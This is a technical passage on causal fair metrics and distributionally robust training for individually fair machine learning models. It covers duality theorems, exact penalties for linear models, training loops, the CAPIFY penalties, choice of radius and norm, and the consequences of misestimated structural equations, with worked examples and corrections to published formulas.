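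Researchers who defend causal models have tried several ways around the modularity problem. Kilbertus and colleagues propose intervening on proxies, such as names or languages spoken at home, instead of on race itself. A model $R$ shows no proxy discrimination if

$$\Pr(R \mid do(P = p)) = \Pr(R \mid do(P = p'))$$

for all values of the proxy $P$. A metric could follow suit by treating the name as the protected attribute, so that a twin is the same applicant with another name. This is much easier to define, but it leaves every effect of race that doesn't pass through the name.

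Others replace race with the perception of race. Hu and Kohler-Hausmann (2024) describe this approach as predominant in causal inference, but dispute it. In *Modeling Discrimination with Causal Abstraction*, Mossé, Schechtman and colleagues (2025) think the same problem arises for perception, because people's perception of race is closely tied to their perception of names and schooling. They also doubt the philosopher Naftali Weinberger's proposal to treat names as signals that race causes, because restoring modularity would require treating schooling and social position as signals too. Race would then consist only of appearance and ancestry, a view that the critics reject from the start.

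Mossé and colleagues themselves propose describing race at two levels. Their analogy is a bird trained to peck at red things. When it pecks at a crimson object, it does so because the object is crimson and also because the object is red, but nobody can change the object's color from red to blue while keeping it crimson. Red and crimson therefore belong in separate models, linked by a rule that says which shades count as red. Likewise, race belongs in a higher-level model and its constituents, perhaps including names and education, in a lower-level one. Modularity has to hold only within each model. Changing a person's race then means changing some of its constituents.

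This defends the idea that race can be a cause, but it makes the twin less definite. Changing "Greg" to "Jamal" on a résumé and changing "Harvard" to "Howard" may both count as changes of race, and employers may respond to them differently. The choice of change wouldn't matter if every such change had the same effect. Mossé and colleagues leave open whether they do, and they accept that deciding which changes to test is partly a moral question.

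They illustrate it with *Bostock v. Clayton County*, in which an employer had fired a gay man. The Supreme Court's majority compared him with a woman attracted to men, who would have kept her job, and found sex discrimination. The dissenters compared him with a woman attracted to women, who would have been fired too. Changing only a person's sex gives the majority's comparison in a dataset that records sex and the sex each person is attracted to, but the dissenters' comparison in one that records sex and sexual orientation. The two datasets contain the same information, yet a rule against employing gay people violates the metric based on the first and satisfies the metric based on the second.

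## Training against the worst case: the dual problem, penalties and algorithms

Once someone has decided which effects to discount, training requires computing the worst-case loss within the radius every time the model's parameters change. The basic causal fair metric simplifies this search. Switching the sensitive attribute has zero transport cost, so the adversary gives each person whichever value produces the highest loss. The rest of the search is over noise terms, where distance is an ordinary norm. For linear models, the worst-case loss has a short formula, so training doesn't need to simulate the adversary.

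### Duality in two steps

Write a person's semi-latent position as $(a, u)$, and let $g^{-1}(a, u)$ be the features that the structural equations produce from it. For each noise vector $u$ and label $y$, take the highest loss over the possible attribute values:

$$\tilde\ell(u, y) = \max_{a}\ \ell\big(g^{-1}(a,u),\, y,\, \theta\big).$$

The average of $\tilde\ell$ over the data is the twin loss. Replacing the original loss with $\tilde\ell$ removes the attribute from the adversary's problem:

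$$\sup_{\mathbb Q \in \mathbb B_\delta(\mathbb P)} \mathbb E_{\mathbb Q}[\ell] \;=\; \sup_{\mathbb Q' \in \mathbb B_\delta(\mathbb P_{U,Y})} \mathbb E_{\mathbb Q'}\big[\tilde\ell(U,Y)\big],$$

where $\mathbb P_{U,Y}$ is the joint distribution of noise terms and labels. The left side cannot exceed the right, because moving someone from $(a,u)$ to $(a',u')$ costs as much as moving from $u$ to $u'$ and produces a loss of at most $\tilde\ell(u',y)$. The right side cannot exceed the left, because an adversary who has moved someone to $u'$ can then pick the worst attribute value for free.

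Ordinary duality applies to what remains. For a positive radius, the worst-case loss is

$$\min_{\lambda\ge 0}\left\{\lambda\delta^p + \mathbb E\Big[\sup_{u'}\big\{\tilde\ell(u',y)-\lambda\|u-u'\|^p\big\}\Big]\right\}.$$

The order of two maxima doesn't matter, so the search for each person can also start from every twin and shift that twin's noise terms by some amount $\Delta$:

$$\max_a\ \sup_{\Delta}\ \big\{\ell\big(g^{-1}(a,u+\Delta),y,\theta\big)-\lambda\|\Delta\|^p\big\}.$$

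This is the causal strong duality theorem of Ehyaei and colleagues. Their proof relies on a theorem of Blanchet and Murthy that requires a positive cost between different points, which excludes twins. This condition holds after the first step because the norm distance between any two different noise vectors is positive. The theorem also requires the loss to be upper semicontinuous, meaning that its value at a point is never below the limit of its values along a sequence approaching that point. $\tilde\ell$ keeps this property when the attribute has finitely many values.

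The general duality theorem from the Background, which Zhang, Yang and Gao (2022) prove in *A Simple and General Duality Proof for Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Optimization*, covers twins without the first step. It does not require positive distances, although Ehyaei and colleagues list it among the theorems that do. *Unifying Distributionally Robust Optimization via Optimal Transport Theory* (2023) contains another theorem that covers twins, for data confined to a closed and bounded region.

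The theorem by Ehyaei and colleagues has a misprint in both the preprint and the conference version. The penalty inside the supremum is printed as $\lambda^p d$, but their general duality formula and their remark after the theorem use $\lambda d^p$. The two agree only when $p = 1$. Suppose that $p = 2$, the radius is 0.1, and the loss rises by 1 for each unit of movement. The worst-case plan moves everyone by 0.1, which uses the whole budget and raises the average loss by 0.1. The formula with $\lambda d^p$ gives this increase at $\lambda = 5$, while the printed version gives 0.01.

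One line of the proof also moves the maximum over attribute values outside the expectation, which would force the adversary to choose a single value for the whole population. For example, a model might err on one of two applicants only in group 0 and on the other only in group 1. An adversary who chooses a group for each applicant separately achieves an error rate of 100%, but one who must put both in the same group achieves 50%. The proof's final formula has the maximum back inside the expectation, so the theorem is correct, and the two-step argument does not use the faulty line.

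The requirement of a positive radius matters when the loss can jump. Zhang and colleagues give an example that can be adapted to lending. Suppose every applicant would repay and has a noise term of 1, and the lender approves anyone at 1 or above. With any positive radius, the adversary can push everyone just below 1, so the error rate is 1. At radius zero the true error rate is 0, but the dual formula still gives 1. Losses that change continuously with the noise terms, at a bounded rate, don't have this problem, and their worst-case value at radius zero is the twin loss.

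### An exact penalty for linear models

Suppose that the causal model is linear, so that a matrix $M$ turns semi-latent positions into features. A linear model's score is then

$$\theta^\top v = (M^\top\theta)^\top (a,u) = w_A\, a + w_U^\top u,$$

where $w_A$ and $w_U$ are the protected and non-protected parts of $M^\top\theta$. The number $w_A$ is the total effect on the score of raising the attribute by one unit, including everything that follows downstream. For a 0/1 attribute, its size is the gap between twins' scores.

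Let the loss be a function $h$ of the score and the label, either $h(y - \theta^\top v)$ for regression or $h(y\,\theta^\top v)$ for classification with labels −1 and 1. Let $L$ be the Lipschitz constant of $h$, its steepest rate of change. For $p = 1$ and an attribute with a bounded range, Ehyaei and colleagues prove that

$$\text{worst-case loss} = \text{twin loss} + \delta\, L\, \|w_U\|_*.$$

The dual norm $\|w\|_*$ is the largest change in the score that a noise shift of length 1 can produce. If the metric uses the Euclidean norm, the dual norm is Euclidean too.

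A noise shift of length $t$ changes the score by at most $t\|w_U\|_*$ and the loss by at most $L$ times that, so an average movement of $\delta$ cannot add more than the penalty. The adversary can get arbitrarily close to this bound by moving a tiny share of the population very far in the direction where the loss eventually rises at its steepest rate. Over such a long distance, the early, flatter stretch has little effect on the average rate of increase.

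This argument requires a loss that keeps rising at rate $L$ at large distances, as the logistic and hinge losses do. Ehyaei and colleagues state the condition with absolute values, so a loss that only falls at that rate would also satisfy it, even though the adversary gains nothing from a falling loss. This doesn't matter for a nonnegative loss, which can keep changing steeply over long distances only by rising. The argument also assumes that the adversary can move people indefinitely far. If test scores are capped at 100, it cannot, and the formula may overstate the worst case.

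### The calculation in the three-variable model

In the three-variable model from the section on building the metric, $X_1$ rises by 2 with the attribute, and $X_2$ depends on both. Its matrix gives

$$M^\top\theta = (\theta_A + 2\theta_1 - \theta_2,\ \ \theta_1-\theta_2,\ \ \theta_2).$$

Ehyaei and colleagues generate labels for this causal model with log-odds of $X_1 + X_2$, so ordinary logistic regression on enough data would learn roughly $\theta = (0, 1, 1)$. The resulting classifier has no weight on $A$ itself, but $M^\top\theta = (1, 0, 1)$, so its score equals $A + U_2$ and differs by 1 between twins.

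The causal penalty uses the norm of $w_U = (0, 1)$, which is 1, whereas Wasserstein training with a Euclidean cost would use the norm of $\theta$, which is $\sqrt 2$. The Euclidean adversary can raise $X_1$ and $X_2$ together at the same cost as any other move of that length. In the causal model, raising $U_1$ raises $X_1$ and lowers $X_2$ by the same amount, which leaves the score unchanged, so the adversary can change the score only by moving $U_2$.

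The dataset in the table is a single person, $(1, 2, -1)$, whose noise terms are both zero and whose twin is $(0, 0, 0)$. The loss is the logistic loss $\log(1 + e^{-y\,\theta^\top v})$, with a Lipschitz constant of 1, and $\delta = 0.05$. The last column is for a model that also has a weight of −1 on $A$.

| Loss | $\theta = (0,1,1)$, label 1 | $\theta = (0,1,1)$, label −1 | $\theta = (-1,1,1)$, either label |
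|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.313 | 1.313 | 0.693 |
| Twin | 0.693 | 1.313 | 0.693 |
| Pointwise worst case | 0.718 | 1.350 | 0.718 |
| Distributional worst case, $p = 1$ | 0.743 | 1.363 | 0.743 |

With label 1, the person's score is 1 and the twin's is 0, so switching the attribute more than doubles the loss. The pointwise adversary can then lower the score by another 0.05. The distributional adversary can split the person's probability. If it leaves 99.9% at the twin and moves the remaining 0.1% by 50 units, the average loss is 0.742, and moving smaller shares farther brings it arbitrarily close to 0.743. Under a Euclidean cost, the adversary cannot reach the twin, so the worst case for this person would be only $0.313 + 0.05\sqrt2 = 0.384$, despite the larger penalty.

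To keep the weights on $X_1$ and $X_2$ and treat twins alike, the model must satisfy $\theta_A + 2 - 1 = 0$, so $\theta = (-1, 1, 1)$ and the score is $U_2$ alone. The model therefore needs $A$ as an input, like the score $X - 4A$ in the college example. Setting $\theta_A = -1$ lowers the twin loss from 1.313 to 0.693 for people with label −1, but doesn't lower it for people with label 1.

### When invariance is a constraint

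An attribute that can take any real value turns equal treatment of twins into a hard constraint, as the college example showed. The formula of Ehyaei and colleagues then becomes

$$\text{ordinary loss} + \delta L\|w_U\|_* \quad\text{subject to}\quad w_A = 0.$$

The ordinary loss replaces the twin loss because the constraint makes them equal.

With a bounded attribute, the model is not required to treat twins alike, but the best model usually does. Any model can be made to treat twins alike by scoring everyone as if they were their own twin with $A = 0$. The new model's loss at noise vector $u$ is one of the losses over which the old model's $\tilde\ell$ takes the maximum, so it is never higher than $\tilde\ell$. Since this holds at every $u$, the worst-case loss does not rise at any radius. Using a person's group to improve predictions cannot lower the worst-case loss, because the training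 objective depends on people only through their noise terms and labels.

With a bounded attribute, the model can therefore still depend on the attribute only if the model's form rules out this change or training stops early. A model without access to $A$, for example, cannot make the change. In the three-variable model, it can treat twins alike only if $\theta_2 = 2\theta_1$, as in the score $X_1 + 2X_2 = 2U_2 - U_1$. This score includes $U_1$, which is unrelated to the label, so the model may do better by keeping some gap between twins.

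Ehyaei and colleagues also have an exact result for larger $p$ when the loss is itself a $p$th power. For linear regression with squared error and $p = 2$,

$$\text{worst-case loss} = \left(\sqrt{\text{twin loss}} + \delta\|w_U\|_*\right)^2.$$

A twin loss of 0.25, a norm of 1 and a radius of 0.05 give a worst-case loss of $(0.5 + 0.05)^2 = 0.3025$. The penalty here grows with the model's errors, whereas with $p = 1$ it depends only on the weights.

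### A first-order formula for nonlinear models

Neural networks and nonlinear causal models rarely allow an exact answer. For $p \ge 2$, bounded noise terms and sufficiently smooth functions, Ehyaei and colleagues propose the approximation

$$\mathbb E\Big[\max_a \ell(\ddot v_a)\Big] + \delta\left(\mathbb E\Big[\max_a \|\nabla_u\ell(\ddot v_a)\|_*^q\Big]\right)^{1/q} + O(\delta^2), \qquad q = \frac{p}{p-1}.$$

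The gradient $\nabla_u$ measures how fast the loss changes when a noise term shifts and the structural equations carry the shift downstream. For instance, if education raises income, the gradient for academic talent includes the model's response to the extra income. With $p = 2$, the second term is $\delta$ times the root mean square of the gradients.

The two maxima are a problem because the formula can take the highest loss from one twin and the steepest gradient from another, though each person can only be one twin at a time. Consider a single person with two twins. The loss is constant at 1 around the first twin, and it rises linearly from 0.5 at the second, with a gradient of 10. With $\delta = 0.01$ and $p = 2$, the formula gives $1 + 0.01 \times 10 = 1.10$.

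The adversary can't get close to that. If it moves all the probability to a point 0.01 from the second twin, the loss is only 0.6, compared with 1 at the first twin. Its best plan is to leave 99% of the probability at the first twin and move 1% to a point 0.1 from the second, where the loss is 1.5. This uses the whole budget, since $0.01 \times 0.1^2 = 0.01^2$, and gives an average loss of 1.005.

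The formula is thus an upper bound, and its error is larger than order $\delta^2$. In this example the true increase is $50\delta^2$, while the formula adds $10\delta$. With finitely many attribute values, we can correct the formula by using the gradient only at the twin with the highest loss, or the steepest such gradient if there is a tie. The corrected estimate is 1.00, which falls short by 0.005, an error of order $\delta^2$.

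For a linear model with logistic loss, the two versions agree because the loss is steepest where it is highest. They differ in the nonlinear test model used by Ehyaei and colleagues, in which $X_1 := 2A^2 + U_1$ and $X_2 := A - X_1^2 + U_2$. Take a person whose noise terms are both zero, with label −1 and score $X_1 + X_2$. In group 0 the loss is 0.693 and the gradient is 0.71. In group 1 the loss is 0.313, but the gradient is 0.85 because $X_2$ responds strongly to $U_1$ there. With a radius of 0.05, the published formula gives 0.736 and the corrected one 0.729. Training on the published formula is still safe, in that to first order it never understates the loss an adversary can cause, but it may reduce accuracy by flattening the loss at twins that don't determine the worst case.

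### The training loop

When no formula is available, the dual problem leads to a loop like SenSR's, except that the search starts from every twin and shifts noise terms instead of features.

1. Draw a batch of people and recover their noise terms from the structural equations.
2. Rebuild each person's features under every value of the protected attribute.
3. From each twin, take gradient steps in the noise terms to maximize the loss minus $\lambda\|\Delta\|^p$, recomputing the downstream features after every step. Keep the best result among the twins.
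4. Update $\lambda$ and the model's parameters as in SenSR, comparing the average of $\|\Delta\|^p$ with $\delta^p$, then repeat with a new batch.

The work in step 3 grows with the number of twins, so a dataset with 20 combinations of protected attributes needs 20 searches per person. Searching only from the twin with the highest loss saves time and is usually enough for small radii. It can fail, though, as in the example with losses of 1 and 0.5, where the adversary's best plan starts from the twin with the lower loss.

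The search is more likely to find the true maximum when $\lambda$ is large. With $p = 2$ and a Euclidean norm, subtracting the penalty lowers the curvature of the loss by $2\lambda$ in every direction. If $2\lambda$ exceeds the largest upward curvature of the loss, the penalized loss has a single peak, which gradient steps can find. A small radius usually means a large $\lambda$, so small radii are easier to handle. With a neural network and a large radius, the search may stop at a local maximum, and training then protects against an adversary weaker than the real one.

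The loop is unsuitable for $p = 1$ with logistic loss. In the worked example, the search diverges for any $\lambda$ below 1, because the loss eventually rises faster than the penalty, and it stays at the twin when $\lambda$ is 1 or above. The multiplier would keep jumping between these two cases, so it is better to minimize the exact formula directly by computing every twin's score, taking the highest loss, adding $\delta\|w_U\|_*$ and differentiating.

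In their experiments on causally fair DRO, Ehyaei and colleagues trained logistic regressions with Adam, a standard gradient method, at a learning rate of 0.001. They used batches of 100 people, ten passes through the data and 100 random seeds. They tested fairness at radii of 0.05 and 0.01 but reported no radius for training, so the results are hard to reproduce exactly.

### CAPIFY's penalties

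CAPIFY, a method from the work on causal adversarial perturbations that appeared at the AAAI conference in 2024, avoids the inner search over twins' neighborhoods. Ehyaei and colleagues start there from the pointwise adversary, with $\Delta$ now standing for its radius. They had found that training against this adversary directly gave unsatisfactory accuracy. They bound its effect instead, and train on

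$$\ell(v) + \mu_1\max_a \ell(\ddot v_a) + \mu_2\,\gamma(\Delta, v) + \mu_3\,\|\nabla_u\ell(v)\|_*.$$

The $\mu_1$ term is the twin loss. The $\mu_3$ term penalizes losses that change quickly with the noise terms. The remaining quantity, $\gamma(\Delta, v)$, is the largest gap between the loss and its linear approximation at $v$ within the radius. It matters for neural networks, which can have a small gradient at a data point and still change abruptly nearby. Ehyaei and colleagues adapted this linearity term from an earlier method for defending neural networks against attacks.

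For the person $(1, 2, -1)$ with label 1, $\theta = (0, 1, 1)$ and $\Delta = 0.05$, the four unweighted terms are 0.313, 0.693, 0.0002 and 0.269. Ehyaei and colleagues set all the coefficients to 1, so the training loss is 1.276, while the pointwise worst case is 0.718. Part of the excess comes from counting the person's own loss separately from the twin loss, which already covers it.

Another part arises because the published derivation drops a factor of $\Delta$. A shift of length $\Delta$ can change the straight-line approximation by at most $\Delta\|\nabla_u\ell\|_*$, so at a radius of 0.05, a coefficient of 1 penalizes the gradient 20 times as heavily as the bound requires. But CAPIFY makes the penalty smaller by measuring the gradient only at the recorded person, where it is 0.269, and not at the twin, where it is 0.5. The coefficients therefore don't correspond to a particular radius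 and are better treated as settings to tune.

The separate ordinary loss also weakens the push to treat twins equally. It depends on the recorded attribute, so a model can lower it by using the attribute to predict better, and this reduction may outweigh the increase in the twin loss. Raising $\mu_1$ makes this less likely. Ehyaei and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot guarantee that the trained classifier will be individually fair.

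### Replacing the population with movable copies

Another approach keeps the distributional adversary but gives it a finite number of points to move. *Distributionally Robust Stochastic Optimization with Wasserstein Distance* (Gao and Kleywegt, 2016) proves that robust optimization over individual points can approximate the Wasserstein problem to any accuracy. We can apply this result to $\tilde\ell$ by replacing each of the $N$ people with $K$ copies, which the adversary moves separately under one shared budget. Each copy takes its worst attribute value without using any of the budget. The approximation never exceeds the true worst case and falls short of it by at most a constant divided by $NK$.

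The four applicants from the Background show how the copies help. The transport costs of causing an error were 0.1, 0.2, 0.4 and 0.8, and with a budget of 0.125 the worst-case error rate was 0.625. With one copy each, the total movement allowed is $4 \times 0.125 = 0.5$. The adversary can cause errors on the first two applicants but not on the third as well, so the error rate is 0.5. With two copies each, the total is 1. The adversary can then cause errors on both copies of the first two applicants and one copy of the third, which is five of the eight copies, so the rate is exactly 0.625.

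The budget must average over all copies:

$$\frac{1}{NK}\sum_{i=1}^N\sum_{k=1}^K d(v^i,w^{ik})^p \le \delta^p.$$

The version printed by Ehyaei and colleagues divides the sum by $N$ alone and sets the limit at $\delta$. With two copies per applicant, that would allow a total movement of only 0.5. The adversary could then move three copies, and the error rate would fall to 0.375, so adding copies would make the approximation worse.

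Gao and Kleywegt also show that the approximation is exact for concave losses. This seldom helps here, because the maximum of several concave functions generally isn't concave.

### Choosing the exponent, the norm and the radius

The exponent $p$ determines how the adversary may distribute its movement. With $p = 1$, it can move a few people implausibly far, as in the example where 0.1% of the probability traveled 50 standard deviations. With $p = 2$, long moves are penalized more heavily, and the worst-case loss for the same person drops from 0.743 to about 0.718, the same as for the pointwise adversary. For linear models, $p = 1$ is convenient because it gives an exact penalty. For neural networks, $p = 2$ is more practical because the worst case depends mainly on how the model behaves near real people. A limit that holds for every individual, not just on average, requires the pointwise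 adversary.

The theory of learning from limited data seems to favor small exponents. Ehyaei and colleagues bound how much worse the trained model can be than the best one under the true population, and parts of their bound are proportional to $\delta^{1-p}$. At a radius of 0.05, this factor is 1 for $p = 1$, 20 for $p = 2$ and 400 for $p = 3$. It comes from the multiplier, which can be as large as $L\delta^{1-p}$ and magnifies errors in the distances. But the growth at small radii is partly an artifact of the proof. With a known metric and a smooth loss, the problem approaches ordinary minimization of the twin loss as the radius shrinks, and no such growth occurs.

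The bound's constants are also too large for choosing a radius. For $p = 1$, one term of the bound is $96\,L D/\sqrt N$, where $D$ is the diameter of the feature space. With $L = D = 1$ and $N = 10{,}000$ people, this term alone is 0.96, more than the loss of 0.693 from guessing at random.

The norm on the noise terms determines which weights the penalty discourages. Suppose $w_U = (3, 4)$. If the metric adds the differences in noise terms, the adversary does best by shifting only the term with the largest weight, and the dual norm is 4. If the metric is Euclidean, the dual norm is 5. If the metric takes only the largest difference, the adversary can shift both terms fully at once, and the dual norm is $3 + 4 = 7$. Penalizing the sum of the weights tends to push small ones to exactly zero, so the model ignores some noise terms. Counting a noise term twice as heavily in the metric halves its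 weight in the penalty.

The radius needs little tuning for fairness between twins, because the adversary can reach all of them at radius zero. A positive radius extends similar treatment to people whose noise terms differ slightly. A natural starting value for the radius is the largest difference, in the units of the metric, that domain experts consider irrelevant to the decision. This works best for the pointwise adversary, where the radius is a limit for each person.

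If the radius $\delta$ is too large, the best model ignores everyone's features. In the three-variable model with logistic loss, the covariance between $U_2$ and the label (coded 0 or 1) is about 0.19. For $p = 1$, each unit of weight on $U_2$ adds $\delta$ to the worst-case loss, while the first small amount of weight reduces the twin loss at a rate of about 0.19. The best model therefore gives everyone the same score at any radius above about 0.19. For $p = 2$, the threshold is about 0.39, so a radius of 0.2 could be reasonable for $p = 2$ but useless for $p = 1$.

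A lender could train at radius zero and at several positive radii, then measure accuracy and the unfair area on held-out data. The run at radius zero shows how much accuracy is lost by treating twins equally, and the other runs show how much more is lost by also protecting near neighbors. A positive radius also gives some protection against small mistakes in the causal model. If the equations are slightly off and place a person's true twin at distance 0.03, a pointwise adversary with radius 0.05 can still reach that twin, but one with radius zero cannot.

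## When the causal model must be estimated

Finding a person's twin requires the structural equations, which in practice someone has to estimate. More data makes the estimate more precise but may not be enough to determine the twin, because two causal models can make the same predictions about everything anyone could observe and still give the same person different twins. In their paper on causal fair metrics, Ehyaei and colleagues demonstrate this with an example adapted from a textbook.

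### Two models that agree on all possible data

Let $V_1$ be the protected attribute. Both models begin with

$$V_1 := U_1, \qquad V_2 := V_1(1-U_2),$$

where $U_1$ and $U_2$ are fair coin flips coded 0 or 1. A further noise term $U_3$ takes each whole number from 0 to $N$ with equal probability and helps to determine $V_3$:

- If $V_1 \ne V_2$, both models set $V_3 := V_1$ when $U_3 > 0$ and $V_3 := V_2$ when $U_3 = 0$.
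- If $V_1 = V_2$, model A sets $V_3 := U_3$ and model B sets $V_3 := N - U_3$.

The models differ only when $V_1 = V_2$, but in that case $V_3$ is equally likely to be any number from 0 to $N$ in both. They therefore produce the same data. They also predict the same result for every experiment, because $V_3$ has the same distribution in both models when $V_1$ or $V_2$ is fixed.

For the person $(1, 0, 0)$, $U_2$ must be 1 because $V_1$ is 1 and $V_2$ is 0, and $U_3$ must be 0 because $V_3$ equals $V_2$. Setting $V_1$ to 0 leaves $V_2$ at 0, so $V_3$ becomes $U_3 = 0$ in model A and $N - U_3 = N$ in model B. The twin is therefore $(0, 0, 0)$ in model A and $(0, 0, N)$ in model B. A randomized trial can't settle which model is right, because in a trial we observe each person's $V_3$ under only one value of $V_1$.

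*Counterfactual World Models* (2026) uses a simpler pair of models to calculate how large the resulting error must be. Let $Y(0)$ and $Y(1)$ be a person's outcomes in groups 0 and 1, and let $U$ be uniform between 0 and 1. One model has $Y(0) = Y(1) = U$, and the other has $Y(0) = U$ and $Y(1) = 1 - U$. Outcomes are uniform in both groups under either model, but a person with $Y(0) = 0.9$ would have an outcome of 0.9 in the other group under one model and 0.1 under the other. For a person with $Y(0) = y$ and any estimate $z$ of $Y(1)$, the average of the two possible squared errors is

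$$\tfrac12\left[(z-y)^2 + (z-(1-y))^2\right] = \left(z-\tfrac12\right)^2 + \left(y-\tfrac12\right)^2.$$

The larger error is at least as big as the average, so no estimate can guarantee a squared error below $(y - \tfrac12)^2$, which is 0.16 for this person. Guessing ½ achieves this bound. Over the whole population, the best guaranteed error is 1/12, the variance of the uniform distribution. Even with infinite data, knowing someone's outcome in one group does not improve this guarantee.

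Ehyaei and colleagues conclude that estimating the metric requires the true structural equations, "irrespective of data quantity or type". Their example supports a weaker claim, that no method works for every causal model. If an analyst rules out some models in advance, the data may determine which of the others is right. In an additive noise model, for instance, a higher noise term raises the outcome by the same amount in both groups. That rules out $1 - U$, so the person with 0.9 has a twin with 0.9. But the data can't justify assuming additive noise, since both models fit equally well.

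### Fitting an additive noise model

The most common approach is to get the causal graph from an expert and estimate the equations by regression. Regressing a feature on its direct causes estimates the feature's average among people with the same values of those causes. If the noise is additive and independent of the causes, this average is the feature's structural function plus a constant, so the residuals estimate the noise terms up to that constant. The constant cancels when the metric subtracts one person's noise term from another's.

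In their work on causally fair DRO, Ehyaei and colleagues fitted linear models to the Adult and COMPAS data in this way, starting from a graph by Nabi and Shpitser. In their equations for Adult, sex, age, country and marital status affect education, and all five affect weekly working hours. There is no arrow from sex to marital status, so a woman and her male twin have the same marital status. If sex does affect marital status in these data, the metric treats that effect as a difference between individuals. In the COMPAS equations, sex, age and race affect the number of prior offenses.

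### How errors in the metric affect training

Suppose the graph is right and the noise really is additive. The fitted equations still contain sampling error, and so does the training data. Ehyaei and colleagues bound the combined effect. They assume that the features and the loss are bounded, and that with probability at least $1 - \epsilon$, every estimated distance is within $M_d N^{-\eta}$ of the true one, where $N$ is the number of people in the data and $\eta$ is some positive number. Then, with probability at least $1 - 2\epsilon$,

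$$\text{excess loss} \le \frac{c_0 + c_1\delta^{1-p} + c_3\sqrt{\log(2/\epsilon)}}{\sqrt N} + c_2\,\delta^{1-p} N^{-\eta}.$$

The excess loss compares the trained model with the best possible one. Both face an adversary who starts from the true population and uses the true metric. Each term on the right has a different source:

- $c_0$ grows with the variety of models that training can choose from, since a richer class is easier to overfit.
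- $c_1\delta^{1-p}$ reflects the difficulty of estimating the dual problem from a sample.
- $c_3\sqrt{\log(2/\epsilon)}$ allows for an unlucky sample and grows as the user demands more confidence. The theorem gives $c_3 = 2\sqrt2\,M$, where $M$ is the largest possible loss, but the proof yields half of that.
- $c_2\,\delta^{1-p}N^{-\eta}$ is the contribution of errors in the metric.

With $D$ for the diameter of the feature space and $L$ for the fastest rate at which the loss changes with causal distance, the metric's contribution written out in full is

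$$2pL\left(\frac{D}{\delta}\right)^{p-1} M_d N^{-\eta}.$$

An error of $\alpha$ in a distance changes its $p$th power by at most $pD^{p-1}\alpha$, and the dual problem multiplies this change by $\lambda$, which is at most $L\delta^{1-p}$. The factor of 2 in the bound appears because the error affects the worst-case losses of both the trained model and the best one. If $L = D = 1$, $\delta = 0.05$, and the distances are off by up to 0.01, the error adds 0.02 to the bound for $p = 1` and 0.8 for $p = 2$. The bound is therefore far more sensitive to errors in the metric when the transport cost is the squared distance.

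When $\eta$ is below ½, the metric error dominates for large datasets. Linear regression on the correct graph normally achieves $\eta = ½$, so quadrupling the data halves every term. With $\eta = ¼$, halving the metric's contribution takes sixteen times as much data. Flexible regressions with many causes usually converge more slowly than linear ones, so the metric error could realistically dominate for nonlinear models.

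The theorem doesn't contradict the impossibility result, because it assumes that the estimated metric converges to the true one. In the example with models A and B, no estimate can converge to the true metric under both models, so no positive $\eta$ exists. Ehyaei and colleagues say their theorem allows DRO on real data without knowledge of the causal model. This is true if the unknown part can be learned from data, such as the coefficients of an additive noise model with a known graph. Otherwise, the metric's contribution may never shrink.

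### When the fitted model is wrong

In the three-variable test model, $X_1 := 2A + U_1$, so the score $\theta_A A + X_1$ differs between twins by $\theta_A + 2$. If an analyst underestimates the effect of $A$ on $X_1$ as 1.5, training sets $\theta_A = -1.5$ to give the estimated twins equal scores, but the real twins' scores still differ by 0.5.

If a lender approves everyone with a score above 0, people with $U_1$ between −0.5 and 0 are approved in group 1 and rejected in group 0. This range contains 19% of people, since $U_1$ is standard normal. An audit based on the same fitted equation would find no unfairness. The estimated metric puts real twins 0.5 apart, so a pointwise adversary with a radius of 0.05 couldn't move a person to their real twin.

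Sampling error is unlikely to explain such a large mistake. With 10,000 people split equally between the groups, the standard error of the estimated effect is only 0.02. A hidden common cause could easily explain it. Suppose the true equation is $X_1 := 2A + H + U$, where $H$ is an unrecorded feature whose average is 0.5 lower in group 1. The group means then differ by 1.5, and collecting more data only makes the wrong estimate more precise. Selection can create the same bias even when nothing causes the protected attribute. For example, a lender's records might cover only people who applied, and members of group 1 with a high $H$ might seldom apply.

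#### Hidden causes of other features

Hidden causes that are unrelated to the protected attribute do less harm. In the model with gender, education and income, suppose that family wealth raises both education and income, so that their noise terms have a correlation of 0.5. Regressing income on gender and education then gives a direct effect of being a man of 0.5 instead of 1, and an effect of a unit of education of 2.5 instead of 2. But being a man also adds one unit of education, so the estimated total effect on income is $0.5 + 2.5 = 3$, which is correct. The twins are also correct.

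The errors no longer cancel if the policy discounts only some causal paths. For instance, a metric that allows the effect through education would correct income for a direct effect of 0.5 instead of 1.

#### Wrong arrows

An arrow drawn the wrong way between two unprotected features can be similarly harmless to the twins. The three-variable test model also has the equation $X_2 := A - X_1 + U_2$. The following equations reverse the arrow between $X_1$ and $X_2$:

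$$X_2 := -A + W_2, \qquad X_1 := 1.5A - 0.5X_2 + W_1.$$

If $W_1$ and $W_2$ are independent normal noise terms with variances of 0.5 and 2, both versions generate the same data. They also give $(1, 2, -1)$ the same twin, $(0, 0, 0)$. But other distances differ between the two versions. Two people whose original noise terms both differ by 0.1 are 0.14 apart under the true model and 0.10 apart under the reversed one, so with a radius of 0.12 they count as similar only under the reversed model.

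Mistakes in the arrows to and from the protected attribute are more serious. Leaving out the arrow from $A$ to $X_1$ amounts to estimating its effect as zero, so the score $X_1$ looks perfectly fair although real twins differ by 2. In *FairPFN*, Robertson, Hollmann and colleagues (2025) warn that wrongly assuming a feature to be independent of the protected attribute can lead to "fairwashing" and a false sense of security. The opposite mistake is to treat a cause of the attribute as an effect. If a modeler draws an arrow from race to birthplace instead of the reverse, changing a person's race in the model also changes their birthplace, and the metric discounts differences that race did not cause.

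### Checks and sensitivity analysis

Some violations can be detected from the data. In an additive noise model, the noise is independent of the causes, so the residuals should have the same distribution in both groups. If they vary twice as much in one group, the analyst can reject the model and try one in which the causes also affect the scale of the noise. Passing this test doesn't confirm the model, though. In the example with $U$ and $1 - U$, the residuals have the same distribution in both groups whichever model is true.

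When the data can't test an assumption, an analyst can estimate how much fairness would suffer if the assumption were false. *The Sensitivity of Counterfactual Fairness to Unmeasured Confounding* (2019) gives a fast procedure for finding the worst-case change in fairness when hidden causes link two variables, and a gradient-based one for larger models. The user specifies how strong the hidden confounding might be. Even under strong confounding, predictors designed to be counterfactually fair lost less fairness than ordinary predictors, including those that omit the protected attribute.

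The same idea can guide training. If the effect of $A$ on $X_1$ could be anywhere from 1.5 to 2.5, setting $\theta_A = -2$ keeps the twin gap within 0.5 in either direction. Halving both weights reduces the maximum gap to 0.25, but the model makes less use of the information in $X_1$ about the applicant.

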